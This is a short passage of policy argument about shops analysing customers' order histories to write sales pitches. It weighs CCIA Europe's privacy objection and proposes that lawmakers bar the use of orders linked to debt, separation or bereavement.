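CCIA Europe's privacy objection is weaker against a shop that already analyses years of orders to write its pitches. Still, a customer might not want the shop to work out that they are separating, even if only to leave them alone. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by barring shops from using orders connected with debt, separation or bereavement to write or time pitches. Shops would then not need to identify which customers were vulnerable.
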